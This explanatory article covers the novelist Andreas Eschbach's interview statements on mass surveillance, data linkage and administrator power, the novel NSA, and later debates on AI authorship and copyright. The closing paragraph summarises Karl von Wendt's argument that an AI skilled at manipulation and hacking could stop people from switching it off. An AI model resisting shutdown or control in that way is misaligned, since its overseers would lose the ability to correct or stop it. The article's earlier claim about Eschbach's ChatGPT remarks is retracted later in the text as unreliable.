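# Andreas Eschbach's interview statements on surveillance, data power and artificial intelligence

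## Who Andreas Eschbach is and how the Snowden disclosures led to his novel NSA

Andreas Eschbach, born in Ulm in 1959, is a German writer of science fiction and thrillers who worked with computers before he could live off his books. In interviews he has discussed mass surveillance (collecting data on a whole population, not only on suspects), the power that comes from holding data about other people and, more recently, artificial intelligence. His best-known book on these subjects is the novel *NSA – Nationales Sicherheits-Amt* (2018), in which the Third Reich has computers, a data network and mobile phones. He traces the novel to a remark he made among friends after 2013, the year Edward Snowden gave journalists secret documents about surveillance by the United States and its partners.

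### From aerospace to databases to novels

Eschbach told Roslyn Fuller in *Surveillance, Technology & The Future of Democracy* that he had meant to become an engineer, because everybody said nobody could make a living from writing, but had failed. He studied aerospace engineering in Stuttgart but did not finish the degree, according to *Handzeichen*, a page in the German careers magazine karriereführer. In the 1980s he worked as a software developer and systems analyst. The reference entry *Eschbach, Andreas 1959–* lists his 1992 non-fiction book on planning and controlling data-processing projects and the IT consultancy he founded in 1993 and managed until 1996.

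Eschbach wrote fiction throughout this time. He published a short story at fifteen, though he later thought little of it. In a 2010 conversation with the Hungarian magazine Galaktika, which the website ekultura.hu put online as *Interview with Andreas Eschbach* (2011), he said that twenty years and at least ten other novels, most of them unfinished, came between that story and his first published novel. He made his first science fiction sale, "Dolls", to the German computer magazine c't; SF Encyclopedia's *Eschbach, Andreas* dates the story to 1991. *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* followed in 1995 (in English *The Carpet Makers*, 2005), and then *Das Jesus Video* in 1998, in which archaeologists open a two-thousand-year-old grave and find the manual for a video camera that is not yet on sale. Nine of his novels have won the Kurd Laßwitz Preis, a major German science fiction award. He has lived in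 Brittany since 2003. For a long time he wrote his books on a word processor he had programmed himself.

Eschbach's later statements draw on his years in computing. When he discusses surveillance, he talks about databases, administrators and data linkage, and rarely about spies. An administrator is a user whose rights include reading, changing and deleting other people's data. Data linkage is the joining of records on one person from different sources to infer something that no single record shows. He knew these subjects from work, and in the 1990s his consultancy designed a database course that was meant to make participants aware of data linkage. This experience gives him some authority on how an organisation's data systems behave, but less on later technology. He left the trade in 1996, before smartphones and social networks and long before the software behind ChatGPT, so he speaks about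 those as a well-informed outsider.

In the Galaktika interview, which took place three years before the Snowden disclosures and did not deal with surveillance, Eschbach made two remarks that help to explain *NSA*. He said that many of his books began with calculations. He also said that a science fiction story should stretch his imagination, make him understand what some strange assumption would be like in practice, and entertain him, which he admitted was asking a lot. *NSA* follows this approach closely, and its plot opens with a calculation of how much food each household buys.

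Eschbach was writing about computers before the Snowden disclosures. Between 2010 and 2012 he published *Black\*Out*, *Hide\*Out* and *Time\*Out*, a series of thrillers for young readers about a seventeen-year-old hacker.

### What Snowden disclosed, and why Germany took it hard

The Guardian and The Washington Post ran the first stories in early June 2013, after Snowden had left Hawaii for Hong Kong. New Hampshire Public Radio's *'The Director' Offers A Glimpse Into The Digital Underground* (2014) marked the anniversary a year later. A German book on the affair, available in extract from the bookseller Lehmanns, puts the number of documents he took at a few hundred thousand. They came from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, and its British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. Snowden said he wanted to tell the public what governments were doing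 in its name and against it.

Two of the programmes in those documents collected data in very different ways. Under PRISM, the National Security Agency obtained data that American internet companies had already gathered for their own business, so it did not have to tap any lines. As US law required, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others handed over e-mails, chats, photographs and stored files belonging to foreign users whom the agency had selected.

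Under Tempora, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, copied traffic from the fibre-optic cables that carry internet data and telephone calls in and out of the country. It kept the content for about three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, when, and from where) for about thirty, so that analysts could search it later. Tempora is a plainer case of mass surveillance than PRISM because GCHQ copied the data before any suspicion arose, whereas PRISM started from chosen targets, though a great many of them. For Eschbach's purposes, PRISM is at least as interesting because it depended on data that people had voluntarily given to companies.

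Germany had two secret police forces in its recent past, the Gestapo and the East German Stasi, and many Germans could remember the Stasi at first hand when the news broke. The German debate quickly moved from intelligence services to companies. Frank Schirrmacher, a co-publisher of the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, told the German international broadcaster DW on 2 July 2013, less than a month after the first stories, that people did not know how intelligence services or companies were reading them. He wanted transparency about stored data as a first step.

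In October, reports emerged that US intelligence had apparently hacked Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, and the dispute over citizens' data became a dispute between allied governments as well. In DW's *Handygate fallout* (2013), the American thriller writer and former CIA operative Barry Eisler said that the news had not greatly surprised him, but that spying on allies was a terrible idea. The journalist Luke Harding, interviewed in March 2014 for DW's *The Snowden Files*, described Merkel as outraged but far too pragmatic to offer Snowden asylum, given the damage to relations with Washington. Harding also mentioned that Snowden had told the European Parliament that Europe's own services were deeply complicit, which made it harder for Germans to treat the surveillance as an American misdeed.

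The argument was still going when Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung Sachsen's *Digitale Schwellen* (2015), a collection of essays on privacy, appeared. Its part on everyday surveillance opens with a chapter on the National Security Agency's ambitions for the internet and goes on to what smartphones and smart televisions record about their owners. Eschbach would later move similarly from discussing the agency to discussing consumer devices.

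### A remark among friends

Eschbach told Fuller that the Snowden case set off a lot of discussions among his friends, during which he realised that most people could not picture what someone could do by misusing data. In one of these conversations he said, "Just imagine if Hitler had had today's technology!" It struck him that this would make a good book, so he sat down and wrote it.

Eschbach's remark keeps the technology the same but changes who controls it. People who are unconcerned about a government's access to phone records usually trust the present government, perhaps without noticing, and the mention of Hitler takes that trust away. His friends knew the facts as well as he did, since the newspapers were full of them, but by his account they could not picture the danger.

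The story rests on Eschbach's memory alone. The novel, *NSA Nationales Sicherheits-Amt*, came out in 2018, five years after the disclosures. He told the story some years after that and gives no date for the conversation. A few minutes later, he also told Fuller that part of the material went back to the database course of the 1990s, which never ran because nobody wanted it. This doesn't undermine his account, but it suggests that the Snowden disclosures probably gave him the occasion for the novel and its villain, while his ideas about what linked records can reveal were already some twenty years old.

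### The novel's premise

In the novel, Charles Babbage actually builds his computer in the nineteenth century, and by the Weimar Republic Germans carry portable telephones and use a data network. The software engineer Andrea Herrmann (2022) describes the rest in *Buchbesprechung*. An imperial office for the control of computers becomes the Nationales Sicherheits-Amt, or National Security Office, which is based in Weimar and has the same initials as the American agency. The Nazis abolish cash on 1 July 1933, so every payment leaves a record. They forbid private data storage, and the office keeps every e-mail, telephone call and bank transaction. The plot follows two of its employees. Helene Bodenkamp, a gifted programmer, uses her access to protect the man she loves, while Eugen Lettke uses his to blackmail people with things they wrote online years before.

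When Fuller asked about *NSA*, Eschbach first stressed that it is not a book about the Nazis. He said he had no particular interest in the period and called the book "a novel about our time only set in the past". The Third Reich serves as a background for a question about the present: what can go wrong with digital technology, social media and the internet if someone puts centralised data to the worst possible use? He chose that dictatorship because every reader already has an image of it. Because he had given his Third Reich robust but basic computing, he left out smart speakers and fitness trackers, although he thinks smart speakers are everything a surveillance technician could wish for.

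Herrmann read the novel as Eschbach does. Her review ends with a list of things from the novel that engineers are building now, including electronic payment, smart electricity meters and facial recognition at railway stations, and she concludes that a fully digital life may not be so desirable. But the plot also draws heavily on real history. The office uses phone location to catch the White Rose, the Munich student resistance group, and it prevents the attempt on Hitler's life in a Munich beer hall in November 1939. Germany wins the war with an atomic bomb built from stolen American plans. The publisher's note on Eschbach leads with the historical question of what would have happened if the Third Reich had had computers, the internet and social media, all under total surveillance.

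Both descriptions are accurate, one of his purpose and the other of the story. But the setting is still a weakness, despite his insistence, because a reader in a settled democracy may well finish the book thinking that such systems are dangerous when Nazis control them, and feel reassured. Eschbach wants that reader to conclude that the systems are dangerous because nobody can be sure who will control them.

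German science fiction readers and critics liked *NSA*, which won the 2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis for best German novel (Locus, *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners*, 2019).

### The interviews, and what came after the novel

The conversation with Fuller is the fullest English text of Eschbach's views on data and democracy. She conducted it for a Solonian Democracy Institute series in which academics and writers describe the conditions that a democracy needs. The only date on the page is for an update in February 2024, but the talk is clearly older. Eschbach refers to "the current pandemic". He and Fuller discuss Donald Trump in the past tense, as a problem the world used to have, and she places his 2001 novel *Eine Billion Dollar* about twenty years back. He also mentions an Austrian chancellor young enough to govern for another fifty years, who must be Sebastian Kurz, who left office in October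 2021. These details point to 2021, most likely before that October.

The date matters because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. In *ChatGPT und andere »Quatschmaschinen«*, Tuschling, Sudmann and Dotzler (2023) credit the release with intensifying the whole controversy about artificial intelligence. ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound after training on large collections of existing works. It is built on a large language model, a kind of generative AI that its makers train to predict text and then adjust to answer requests.

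Neither the novel nor anything Eschbach told Fuller is a response to that technology. The artificial intelligence in *NSA* is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and it searches people's records for anomalies but does not generate text. It identifies the would-be assassin of 1939 because something in the course of his life does not fit, and near the end of the book it detects that Helene has boarded a train that does not match her ticket. Eschbach's remarks on ChatGPT came later and express a different worry, closer to his own work as a writer.

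The 2010 Galaktika conversation also survives in full and in English, though it deals with his craft. karriereführer asked him ten questions in German when he was 55, including what he would do with the time gained if machines took over all the unpleasant work on earth. Eschbach's German statements appear in English translation, so their exact phrasing deserves less weight than in the two English texts. The same caution applies to radio talks known only from a station's written summary, because an editor chose what to keep and often how to phrase it.

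## His warnings about surveillance and data power

Most database records about people are dull, such as what they ate for lunch, what they bought at the supermarket or which train they took. Eschbach's central warning is that these records become dangerous when someone combines them. He also thinks that people give away much of this data themselves, and that computers by their nature put a few users in charge of the others.

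### Harmless records, joined

In the 1990s, Eschbach and a business partner planned a database workshop for companies, but it never ran. He told Fuller that it was a normal course in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, except that it would also demonstrate data linkage. In one example, based on the company canteen, the workshop would have supplied the data and left participants to conclude that an employee who always takes a certain kind of food might be ill and so should not be promoted.

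Linking canteen records to employees' health takes little technical work. Suppose the canteen stores an employee number, a dish and a date so that the company can deduct the price from wages, while the personnel office stores the same number with a name and a position. Neither table contains health data, but one query can match them through the shared number. Anyone who knows which diet goes with which illness can then infer which employees are ill.

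The guess may be wrong, since somebody who eats the low-salt dish every day may simply like it. But he loses the promotion either way, and he will probably never hear the reason, so he cannot correct the mistake.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made the same point before Eschbach did, in its 1983 judgment on the national census. It held that no piece of data is trivial under automatic data processing, because its importance depends on how someone can use it and what they can link it with. Eschbach's canteen example illustrates this principle well and is easier to picture than the court's wording.

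He also said there are already marketing firms that know a woman is pregnant before she does, because they have drawn conclusions from different sources, and that send her advertising to match. The usual example is the American retailer Target, which Charles Duhigg described in the New York Times Magazine in 2012. A statistician at the company studied what women on its baby registry had bought during pregnancy and picked out about twenty-five products, including unscented lotion and certain supplements, which he used together to give each shopper a pregnancy score and a rough due date. In the best-known episode, a man complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and later apologised because she was in fact pregnant.

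So the father did not know, but nothing in the story suggests that the daughter didn't. Women who sign up to a baby registry know they are pregnant, and many shop differently because they know. A model built on their purchases will mostly identify other women who also know. A wristband or a cycle-tracking app might conceivably detect a pregnancy before the woman does, but that would be a different case. Judged by the Target case, Eschbach's claim is therefore an exaggeration. His argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because a company that learns of a pregnancy before the woman has told her family or her employer already has power over her.

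### The food calculation

In the novel *NSA*, the surveillance office links data to hunt for people in hiding. According to Herrmann's review, it calculates how many calories of food each Amsterdam household buys per registered resident. It then sorts the households by this figure, orders a few raids and finds Anne Frank and the others hiding with her.

To use invented figures, suppose a person needs 2,200 kilocalories a day. A household with four registered residents then needs 4 × 2,200 × 30 = 264,000 kilocalories over thirty days. If it buys 396,000, the surplus is 132,000, which is what two more people would need. The office cannot detect this from a single receipt. It needs the population register and records of nearly all the household's purchases, so it matters that the regime in the novel has abolished cash.

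But a surplus can have other causes, such as teenage sons, heavy manual work, a large dog, tins stored in case of shortages, or shopping for an old neighbour. Suppose that 100 of a city's 100,000 households are hiding someone, and that the test catches 90% of those households and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Illustrative figures | Households | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding someone | 100 | 90 |
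| Hiding nobody | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged households, about 4%, are hiding anyone. Households hiding no one outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the hits.

Linking more data can improve on this. According to Herrmann, the office in the novel compares the households it has already caught and finds that all had bought an extension ladder and a camping toilet within a short time. Suppose that 60% of hiding households have made those two purchases and only 1% of other households have, regardless of how much food they buy. This would narrow the 2,088 flagged households to 54 that are hiding someone and about 20 that are not. Nearly three raids in four would succeed, although the office would miss 46 of the 100 hiding households instead of 10. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because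 large families who go camping also buy a lot of food.

A dictatorship might well use even the crude version. To find 90 households that are hiding someone by knocking on doors at random, the police would have to search about 90,000 homes, but the test gives them a list of 2,088. The nearly 2,000 innocent families on that list suffer for the errors, and they cannot vote the government out or take it to court. In a constitutional state, a judge ought to refuse a search warrant based on a 4% chance.

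The errors may even help the regime. Siepmann (2026), in *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam*, a column for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, imagines a small window in her living room through which a state security officer could watch her at any time. She would stop reading Brecht, switch off a documentary about how terrorists built a bomb, and choose her words carefully when criticising the government among friends. In her view, surveillance makes people obedient even when nobody is watching. By the same reasoning, a raid on an innocent family frightens the whole street and may deter someone from taking in a refugee, an effect the regime's hit rate would not measure.

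This answers an objection that engineers often raise against stories like *NSA*, that such systems make too many mistakes to work. Whether 4% is good enough depends on what the user does with a hit and who bears the consequences of a mistake. A shop that sends baby coupons to the wrong woman loses only the postage, so it too can tolerate a high error rate.

### Carelessness, display and the privacy of the powerful

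Fuller told Eschbach that people talk a great deal about privacy but keep giving it away. She said consumers seemed to care much less than she would have expected and now wore devices that recorded them. Eschbach gave two reasons. He said people are careless, using things because they are useful and because they have not yet had bad experiences with them. They also want to present themselves on Instagram and Facebook and be famous in a small way.

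He thinks this has reversed an old arrangement. People used to know a lot about kings, politicians and film stars and did not think about ordinary people. Now they can learn a lot about their neighbours, or at least the flattering version their neighbours post, while the powerful guard their privacy. As an example, he said most people know only the name and face of Google co-founder Larry Page. "So we are making ourselves prey," he concluded.

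Some evidence supports the charge of carelessness. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many students, including some who had said they cared about privacy, gave away their friends' e-mail addresses for a free pizza. This is close to what Eschbach describes, except that the data belonged to other people.

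Surveys suggest another explanation. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of American adults said the risks of data collection by companies outweighed the benefits, and 62% thought it impossible to get through daily life without companies collecting data about them. These people sound resigned rather than careless. That matters for what Eschbach is trying to do, because a novel or a workshop can alert people who have never thought about the danger but does little for those who see it and have no alternative. Better rules would help those people more.

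Eschbach could have made his point about bad experiences more strongly. Experience teaches people caution when harm follows quickly and they can tell what caused it. The employee in the canteen example loses a promotion without connecting it to his lunch. Lettke's blackmail victims in the novel wrote their forum posts years before he used them. Even sensible people in these situations would learn too late or not at all.

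The wish to be seen explains why people share photographs and opinions, but not why they buy food or carry phones. Yet the worst inferences in *NSA* depend on records of purchases and movements, which people in the novel can't avoid leaving because every payment is electronic. "Prey" is a fair word for their position, but "making ourselves" puts too much of the blame on them.

Eschbach's view that powerful people are secretive also has obvious exceptions. Donald Trump posted on Twitter constantly while he was president of the United States, and Elon Musk later bought the company. Eschbach could answer that these men show only what they want to show, as his neighbours do. Fuller made a similar point about film stars, who were already trying to control their image decades ago. Fuller also suggested, and Eschbach agreed, that people may have a great deal of information and be scrutinising the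 wrong targets.

The more serious inequality is in who holds records about whom. Google can look up what a user searched for on a given evening, but the user has no comparable file on Larry Page. Eschbach came close to this point when he spoke about Amazon's smart speakers, although he did not discuss what the company does with the recordings. Elsewhere in the conversation, he mentioned news that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had sold shares to raise four billion dollars for his spaceship company. The public knows about such sales because American law requires senior figures in listed companies to report them. The law therefore partly determines how much privacy powerful people have, and legislators can reduce it.

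Eschbach does think about power in terms of rules, but he applied the idea to money and left data out. Rich people have always influenced governments to their own benefit, he said, even in a village, where the biggest taxpayer has only to threaten to leave and the mayor will make an exception for him. He called this the original sin of corruption. He accepts that there will be rich people, and as a former entrepreneur he thinks that taking a risk has to pay, but he finds the present rules unfair. Some of his numbers were loose. He put the top American tax rate in the 1960s at 98% and today's at "17% or something", whereas the top federal income tax rate fell from 91% to 70% in that decade, apart from a temporary surcharge at its end, and now stands at 37%. (The very rich often pay a much smaller share of their gains, which is probably what he had in mind.)

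The village story applies quite well to technology companies. A company that holds data on most of a country's citizens can influence the government for the same reason the big taxpayer can, and the government may also want its data. The Snowden disclosures, for example, showed American internet companies handing over their foreign users' data because the law required it. Eschbach did not tell Fuller what should be done about such companies, whether stricter data protection, forced break-ups or public ownership. He argued only that people should debate laws as keenly as football fans debate a rule change.

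### Is digital technology undemocratic?

While they were arranging the interview, Eschbach had told Fuller that he considered digital technology inherently undemocratic, and she asked him to explain. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A computer has to have an operating system.
2. Every operating system, apart from the most primitive early one, divides its users into normal users and administrators.
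3. Administrators can do whatever they want, including changing a user's data without the user noticing, while users can do only what administrators allow.
4. For technical reasons it cannot work in any other way.

His conclusion also requires the unstated premise that a system is undemocratic if some people hold power over others who have no say in it.

He added that every technology is top-down and that there is no democratic bicycle. The comparison weakens his claim, because a bicycle's only rider has nobody to rule over, so it is not undemocratic either. A home computer can be much the same, with one person as both user and administrator. Apple sold the Macintosh on this promise in 1984. Zurawski and Kammerer recall in *Was war Surveillance 1.0?* that Apple's television advertisement suggested the personal computer would prevent the central computer, Big Brother. They think the promise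 has been both kept and perverted. The documents Snowden released included slides in which National Security Agency employees alluded to the advertisement and mocked Apple's customers as "zombies" who wanted their own surveillance.

The operating system on a user's own computer matters less than the one on the remote computers she connects to. Someone who administers her own laptop is still an ordinary user of her e-mail provider, her bank and her employer's network, and Eschbach's description fits her position there well. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, and he took secret files out of one of the most heavily guarded organisations in the world.

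Even so, "absolute power" is an overstatement. An organisation can split administrators' duties so that one person runs the servers, another controls the backups, and any change to sensitive records needs two people. It can also record everything administrators do, store the log on a machine they cannot touch, and have outsiders audit it. In the novel, Herrmann reports, the office has logged and stored everything Helene and Lettke did on their computers, and this is their undoing. Those logs protect only the regime, however. An audit benefits a population under surveillance only if somebody independent of the government can examine the logs.

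Encryption goes further because it removes some of the administrator's power. If a message is encrypted on the sender's phone and only the recipient's phone holds the key, the administrator of the server can delete the message but cannot read it. With the usual encryption methods, he also cannot alter it without the recipient's phone detecting the change. In his *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des NSA-Untersuchungsausschusses am 26. Juni 2014* (2014), an expert statement for the parliamentary inquiry into the surveillance, the computer scientist Michael Waidner calls cryptography the foundation of computer security and judges that it can protect even against the National Security Agency.

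Eschbach could still reply that the operator of a messaging service usually needs to know where to deliver a message, so it can see who writes to whom and when. He could add that the operator normally supplies the program too, and an update could copy messages before encrypting them. Users who install updates automatically, as they should for other reasons, would be unlikely to notice. Publishing the source code and letting outsiders check each version reduces this risk, but most people would still have to trust experts they have never met.

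Encryption keys held by users also do little against data linkage. A shop has to know what it sold, and a canteen has to know which meal to charge for, so each holds a record that encryption in transit does not hide from it. Eschbach's administrator argument is therefore most persuasive when combined with his canteen example, though he did not combine them himself.

There is also a political objection. A computer network may need someone with special rights, but the technology does not determine who that is, who appoints them or for how long. The members of a housing cooperative can elect a board that hires the administrator and dismisses him if he reads their mail. A city likewise needs someone in command of the police, and nobody concludes from this that policing is inherently undemocratic. Eschbach has shown that digital systems are hierarchical, but a hierarchy can be accountable to the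 people beneath it. His strongest point is that administrators can change data unnoticed, because voters and members can punish only the abuses they find out about, and computers make some abuses very hard to find.

This matters most for internet voting, which Eschbach supposed was what people meant by digital democracy. Because ballots are secret, a voter cannot look up afterwards how the system counted her vote. Paper ballots let ordinary people watch the count and repeat it. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. Fuller, who favours mass participation and sees digital tools as one way to achieve it, did not defend online voting against him. She called herself quite paranoid and said that even with blockchain,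 a shared digital record meant to resist tampering, she always suspects there is something she doesn't know.

### Rotating officials or elected managers

Fuller's own model is ancient Athens. The Athenians chose many administrators at random, rotated them constantly, and punished corruption harshly. Nobody could predict who would be in charge of what, and it was hard to keep secrets with so many people involved.

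Eschbach agreed that avoiding corruption is an underrated goal, but he asked how this would scale, which he said is the standard question in Silicon Valley. Greek cities were small, and size brings complications. He also doubted that people want to take part in everything, because the world is too complicated and studying every issue before voting is too much effort for too little influence. He thought people would rather pay someone to govern. In his view, they want managers who will set the rules fairly, but they still elect kings and queens, who were useful for leading a people to war.

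The objection about scale applies to a mass assembly, which cannot hold eighty million people. It applies less to choosing officials by lot, since a random group of five hundred represents a large country about as well as a small city. Eschbach also praised Switzerland, where people vote frequently on local matters and even raise their own taxes to pay for a swimming pool. He took it as a good sign that hardly anyone outside the country knows who heads its government. The Swiss example suggests that people will make the effort when the question is local and their vote matters.

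Rotation would also address his complaint about administrators more directly than managers would. An official who has access to the data for only a few months has little time to build a file on an enemy, and a successor may discover what he did. But every new official is another person who could copy the data, and drawing lots does not select for the skills needed for a large computer system.

Managers, by contrast, look rather like administrators. They are a small group with special rights, acting for people who would prefer not to be bothered. The important difference is that voters can dismiss managers, though Eschbach was not confident that voters choose well. He complained of politicians with questionable competence and little experience outside politics, and asked how Trump could have got onto a ballot. He would halve the number of members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and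 pay them double. He also said that governments increasingly pass laws by burying them deep inside unrelated ones. If a new surveillance power were passed that way, voters might not notice it and so might not know to dismiss the politicians responsible.

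## His views on ChatGPT, the future of writers and the danger of AI to humanity

Eschbach's views on artificial intelligence are much harder to document than his views on surveillance. His best-documented contribution is a podcast from late 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. A search for later interviews found no text in which he discusses ChatGPT, says whether he uses it, or considers its effect on writers' incomes, though he may well have done so somewhere. No quotation supports the earlier description of his ChatGPT remarks as a different worry closer to his own work, so that description is unreliable.

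### A podcast in 2020

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) ran a research project on whether AI could become conscious. The project's head, Karsten Wendland, interviewed twelve guests for a podcast called *Selbstbewusste KI* ("Self-aware AI"). Most were academics, including philosophers, a theologian and a professor of AI. Eschbach was the guest in the eleventh episode, which lasts 55 minutes. It probably appeared on 24 November 2020. KIT had announced a new episode every Tuesday until 1 December, and the transcript of the tenth, *Die größte Hoffnung wäre, die Dystopien zu verhindern* (Wendland, 2020), is dated 17 November.

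The episode's title translates as "Most SF novels are meant as a warning, not as an instruction manual". *Das große Staffelfinale* (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021) includes it in a list of episodes printed with the transcript of the closing discussion. Other titles in the list seem to state the guest's own position, such as "Robots will soon possess consciousness", so this one very likely reflects Eschbach's view, though an editor may have tightened the wording. It also fits his description of *NSA* as a worst-case scenario.

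Readers do sometimes use a cautionary novel as a manual and ignore its warning. Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) gave the name "metaverse" to a virtual world in which people escape a ruined America. In October 2021, eleven months after the podcast, Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced that it would build one. Novelists can't control this, and a warning's vividness may make it attractive as a blueprint.

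In 2020, people also meant something rather different by AI. The project's description names Siri, Alexa, the robot Sophia and IBM's Watson as the systems that had made the public wonder about machine consciousness. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, that summer, but few people outside the field had tried it. Eschbach's statements from that time can't be counted as forecasts about machine-written novels. He was clearly interested in AI, since he also contributed to *Wie künstlich ist Intelligenz?* ("How artificial is intelligence?"), a 2020 anthology of science fiction stories.

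### Whether a language model can write a good novel

In 2010, Eschbach wanted a science fiction story to stretch his imagination, make a strange assumption real and entertain him. He had human authors in mind, but all three criteria concern the reader's experience, so a reader could in principle check them without knowing who or what wrote the book.

Nina George, a German novelist and former president of the European Writers' Council, argues instead from what writers do. In the debate *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* (Bajohr, George and Paterno, 2025), she said that these programs calculate probabilities from patterns in what somebody had fed into them. They can neither read themselves nor understand content, she argued, whereas an author constantly reflects on the book, reaches new insights by writing, and takes responsibility for characters and language. She agreed that authors would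 not become superfluous.

Hannes Bajohr, a philosopher and author who has written a novel with AI, objected that literature need not be self-reflection or original invention. He said this view of literature may hold for conventional novels, but some literary traditions work by rules that writers impose on themselves. He also does not think the machine replaces him, and in a 2023 interview with Raab, *Hannes Bajohr*, he called it a tool that at first only does what he tells it to.

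Bajohr's objection works against a general theory of literature, but he partly concedes the point for conventional novels, which are what Eschbach writes. For such novels, George's argument is incomplete, because she describes how a good book comes about, and it doesn't follow that a text produced in another way must be worse to read.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three commercial language models produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of fifty well-known authors. 159 readers, 28 of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing their origin. The researchers reported the result as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if readers preferred the machine-written passages and below 1 if they preferred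 the human ones.

| Experts' judgement | Ordinary prompting | After further training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

With ordinary prompting, the experts strongly preferred the human writers, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works at a time, the experts preferred its writing instead. So the first column reflects how a general-purpose chatbot usually writes more than any limit of the technology. The second column also makes it hard to maintain that good prose requires a writer who understands it, unless good prose is defined as prose written by a person.

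Unlike a novel, though, a 450-word passage tests sentences and tone but hardly tests plot, in which a detail on page 20 may have to become important on page 400. Bajohr has written about this difference in an essay on AI and narrative form whose title means "Cohesion without coherence", published in the collection *Schreiben nach KI* ("Writing after AI", Matthes & Seitz Berlin). A text can have plenty of cohesion, the linking of sentences through pronouns, repeated names and words such as "therefore", but little coherence, the sense that the whole makes.

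Early machine-written fiction was incoherent partly because the open models available to experimenters around 2022 could often process only about 1,500 words at a time. By the second chapter, the model no longer had access to the first. Later models can take in an entire novel at once, which removes one obstacle but doesn't show that their plots are any good. In a fair test, readers would finish whole books and judge them blind. Eschbach's books often begin with a calculation and follow its consequences for several hundred pages, so plot is the part of the craft that matters most in his case.

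### Training on books, and what authors earn

Magazines that buy stories from beginners, as one did from Eschbach in 1991, were among the first to be affected by ChatGPT. In February 2023 the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside some 700 genuine ones. The machine-written stories were mostly bad, according to its editor, Neil Clarke, but someone still had to read enough of each one to judge it. In September of that year Amazon limited authors using its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, which suggests that some had been uploading more than that.

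Even bad machine-written books can therefore harm authors by taking up editors' time and crowding search results. An author with a publisher and a familiar name has some protection from this, but Eschbach would have had very little in 1991.

*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), a University of Cambridge report, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. Of these, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. About half thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work entirely. A third used generative AI themselves, mostly for tasks such as looking things up.

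These are novelists' own estimates, and an author whose royalties fall can rarely tell why. Incomes were also falling long before ChatGPT. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects copying fees for British writers, put the median income of full-time authors at £12,330 in 2006 and £7,000 in 2022. Some of the 39% may have lost copywriting or translation jobs that used to support their novel writing. Those losses are real, but they are little help in judging whether readers are choosing machine-written fiction. The survey is decent evidence that AI is adding to an existing decline, though it gives little indication of how much.

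In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected a claim by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a non-profit association that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset for AI training. The court held that the scientific research exception in German copyright law covered the download, and the appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025. Neither decision concerned the training of a commercial model.

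The Munich Regional Court went further in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Simple requests made ChatGPT return the lyrics largely word for word. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long for this to be chance, so the model must contain them in some form, and that this form counts as a copy because a user can recover the text from it. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner has objected, but the court found that this permission does not cover keeping the works inside the finished model. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users who typed the requests. The judgment was open to appeal.

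Novelists may find it hard to rely on this victory. Song lyrics are short and appear on thousands of websites, so they recur often in a model's training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that one of Meta's models had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost completely, but that most of the books they tested had not been memorised to this extent. A less famous novelist would probably struggle to prove what GEMA proved.

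The experiment with the fifty authors also points to a kind of loss that neither German case addressed. The models produced new passages in an author's style at a median cost of $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7% less than a professional writer would charge. Because copyright protects a text but not its style, these imitations may be lawful even if an author can stop a company from copying his books for training.

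### Machines acting on their own, or people using them

Eschbach joined the closing discussion of the Karlsruhe podcast from his home in Brittany. Pupils from a grammar school in Bensheim asked the questions, and Wendland and colleagues published the transcript in November 2021. One pupil asked whether people could program consciousness into an AI or whether it would develop a different consciousness by itself. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs answered that a machine may react to a stimulus but feels nothing, because it is not alive. Ralf Otte, a professor of AI in Ulm, said that engineers can reproduce thinking and learning quite well but cannot reproduce consciousness at all.

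Otte's distinction matters to whether AI is dangerous, because a machine could do harm with only the abilities he thinks engineers can already give it. A lack of feelings does not make a program safer if it plans well towards a bad goal.

The novelist Karl Olsberg, whose real name is Karl von Wendt, writes about that danger. Heil, who interviewed him after ChatGPT's success, introduced him as a science fiction writer and an activist. They discussed whether AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's existence, or at least permanently and severely restrict its future. In *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* (2022), an essay for the online forum LessWrong, von Wendt argued that an AI would be uncontrollable if it beat people at the few skills needed to keep them from switching it off, such as manipulation and hacking, even if it did not equal them at everything.

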